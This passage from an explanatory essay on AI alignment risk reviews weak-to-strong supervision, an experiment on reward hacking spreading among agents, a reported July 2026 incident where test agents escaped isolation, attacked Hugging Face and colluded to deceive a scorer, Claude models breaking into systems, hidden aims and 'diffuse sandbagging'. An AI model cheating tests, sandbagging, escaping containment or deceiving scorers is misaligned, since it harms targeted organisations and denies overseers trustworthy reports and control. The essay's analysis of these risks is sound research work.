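The same post mentions that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in a filter meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. This shows that a well-funded company can go almost a year without noticing that one of its safeguards isn't fully working, although a gap in a filter is not a hidden aim. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limit of its argument, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A March review by METR (2026) had already raised a similar concern about the company's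 alignment tests.

### Work that people cannot check

People train and supervise models partly by judging their work. Judging it gets harder as the work becomes more difficult. Aschenbrenner gave the example of a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for anyone to understand. If people can't see what is wrong with the code, they can't train the model to write it differently.

AI companies have a commercial reason to find better ways to judge a model's work, because they can't easily improve a model at tasks whose results they can't judge. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but there is no such check for a business plan or a safety argument. A company could use other AI models to judge the results, but then it has to know whether their judgments are reliable.

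In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman model. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, with the best method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train chatbots.

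The market will reward methods that make a model's work more useful. It is less likely to reward methods for showing that the work is also honest when nobody can check it, because the customers who need those methods can't otherwise tell honest work from dishonest work.

### Many systems interacting

Companies usually test one model at a time, but agents increasingly work in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

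Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer rejected it, with 34 percent of the agents that had seen a rejected cheat still cheating. The habit also carried over to new tasks with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

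So a low cheating rate for a single agent may offer little protection to a large group. If each of 100 agents has a 1 percent chance of cheating on its own, the chance that at least one will cheat is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and others may copy that one. Vaid's agents worked in an artificial setting that made cheating tempting, so ordinary rates may be lower, but the comparisons between groups show that exposure caused much of the cheating.

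In a more serious, real incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Hugging Face had not bought anything from OpenAI for this purpose, so customer choice would not have protected it. OpenAI still had a motive to prevent the attack, to avoid bad publicity and possible liability. But if agents from several companies cause harm together, it may be hard to establish which company should pay. Each developer could also show that its own agent usually behaves well alone.

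### Repair by trial and error

Most technologies become safe through repeated failure and repair. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth expects that people will probably fix an AI system's problems if they can see what goes wrong and try again. The worst outcomes are therefore most likely where trial and error fails, and research that depends on trial and error does little to prevent them.

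Trial and error can fix a problem only if people notice the failure and survive to correct it. The Comet crashes killed the people on board, but everyone knew that the aircraft had broken up, and engineers were still there to find out why. Cameras recorded Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses, although the company was slow to notice that its first repair had not worked.

People may never notice a subtle cheat. A hidden aim could be worse, because if a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to prevent people from correcting it, its first visible failure would come too late for them to fix it. Wentworth also argued that human feedback can undermine trial and error, because it trains away the problems people notice while leaving the hidden ones in place.

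However, AI systems have had many visible, survivable failures, and companies have responded to them. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. If dangerous models are usually clumsy before they become competent, these early failures will give developers a chance to find the causes. Wentworth's argument is strongest if models' ability to hide problems improves faster than developers' ability to find them, or if models go quickly from clumsy to very powerful.

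### How much time there is

Forecasters disagree greatly about how much time is available. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

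Until then, even the most bullish of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They changed their minds largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check this estimate well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. The forecasters have also predicted progress too early before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their earlier scenario, a figure they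 later revised to about 75 percent. That error is modest compared with their disagreement with other forecasters.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave much later dates for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

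Part of the gap exists because the questions differ. AI could automate research at an AI company well before it could do every job more cheaply than people. The researchers also answered in autumn 2023, before most of the recent progress, and many would probably give earlier dates now. But the wording of the questions can't explain the whole gap, because beating top experts at virtually all tasks is close to the survey's milestone, and Lifland and colleagues think there is a fair chance of that before 2028.

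If it takes six months to find and fix a serious alignment fault, developers have time for about two rounds of repair before the end of 2027 and about forty before 2047. The same rate of spending could be far too little if the work must be finished by 2027 but ample if it can continue until 2047. Faster progress also leaves developers less time to study each model before the next one replaces it.

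Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic that there will be time to fix problems, because they expect people to adopt AI gradually. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. In a more recent essay with Rishi Bommasani, they take the automation of AI research seriously, but still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI's effects occur.

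Gradual adoption would help most with harm that begins at a customer's business, since a hospital, for example, can try a system in one ward before using it everywhere. Gradual adoption would help less with harm that begins inside an AI company, which can start using a new model as soon as it exists. Anthropic's risk report considers catastrophic harm through outside use unlikely compared with harm through the company's own use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research with the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

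### Reasons for optimism

Current models mostly do what people want. Hundreds of millions of people use them for ordinary work, and the great majority of conversations do no serious harm. Rinehart said that misaligned behaviour fell substantially during 2025, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than many others in Gray Swan's tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an unusually large search for bad behaviour. After Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, the company scanned about 481 million records of what its models had done and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

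This is reassuring about one kind of misbehaviour, but the scan would have missed cheats that didn't involve the internet and anything Claude failed to recognise. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four incidents, which Anthropic found only while preparing material for METR. Outside scrutiny can therefore improve detection even when outsiders don't find the problem themselves.

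Optimists also expect AI to do much of the alignment research. OpenAI's former Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. If AI speeds up capabilities research, it could speed up safety research too. Companies could run thousands of these automated researchers, which would remove the shortage of qualified people. And if alignment research becomes cheap, even a company with little interest in safety might do a lot of it.

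Much depends on whether AI speeds up capability research and alignment research equally. If it makes capability research 1.7 times as fast and alignment research 1.3 times as fast, alignment researchers will get only about three quarters as much done between model generations as before. They could get more done than before if AI is especially good at alignment research, or if companies give that research more of their computing power.

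Alignment research could lag because its results are often hard to check. A model can easily test whether a new training method raises a benchmark score, but no benchmark proves that a model has no hidden aims. An automated researcher might also do poor work on purpose. Anthropic's risk report lists this as a separate danger called "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model holds back a little across many tasks.

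Some parts of the work are easier to check. An automated researcher can search for prompts that make another model misbehave, and people can confirm each one by trying it. It can also look for planted aims in models like the one Marks and colleagues trained, where people already know the right answer. A company could start with such tasks, compare the work of several models, and give them harder research only after they proved reliable. That would take time and computing power that the company could otherwise use to get its next model to customers sooner.
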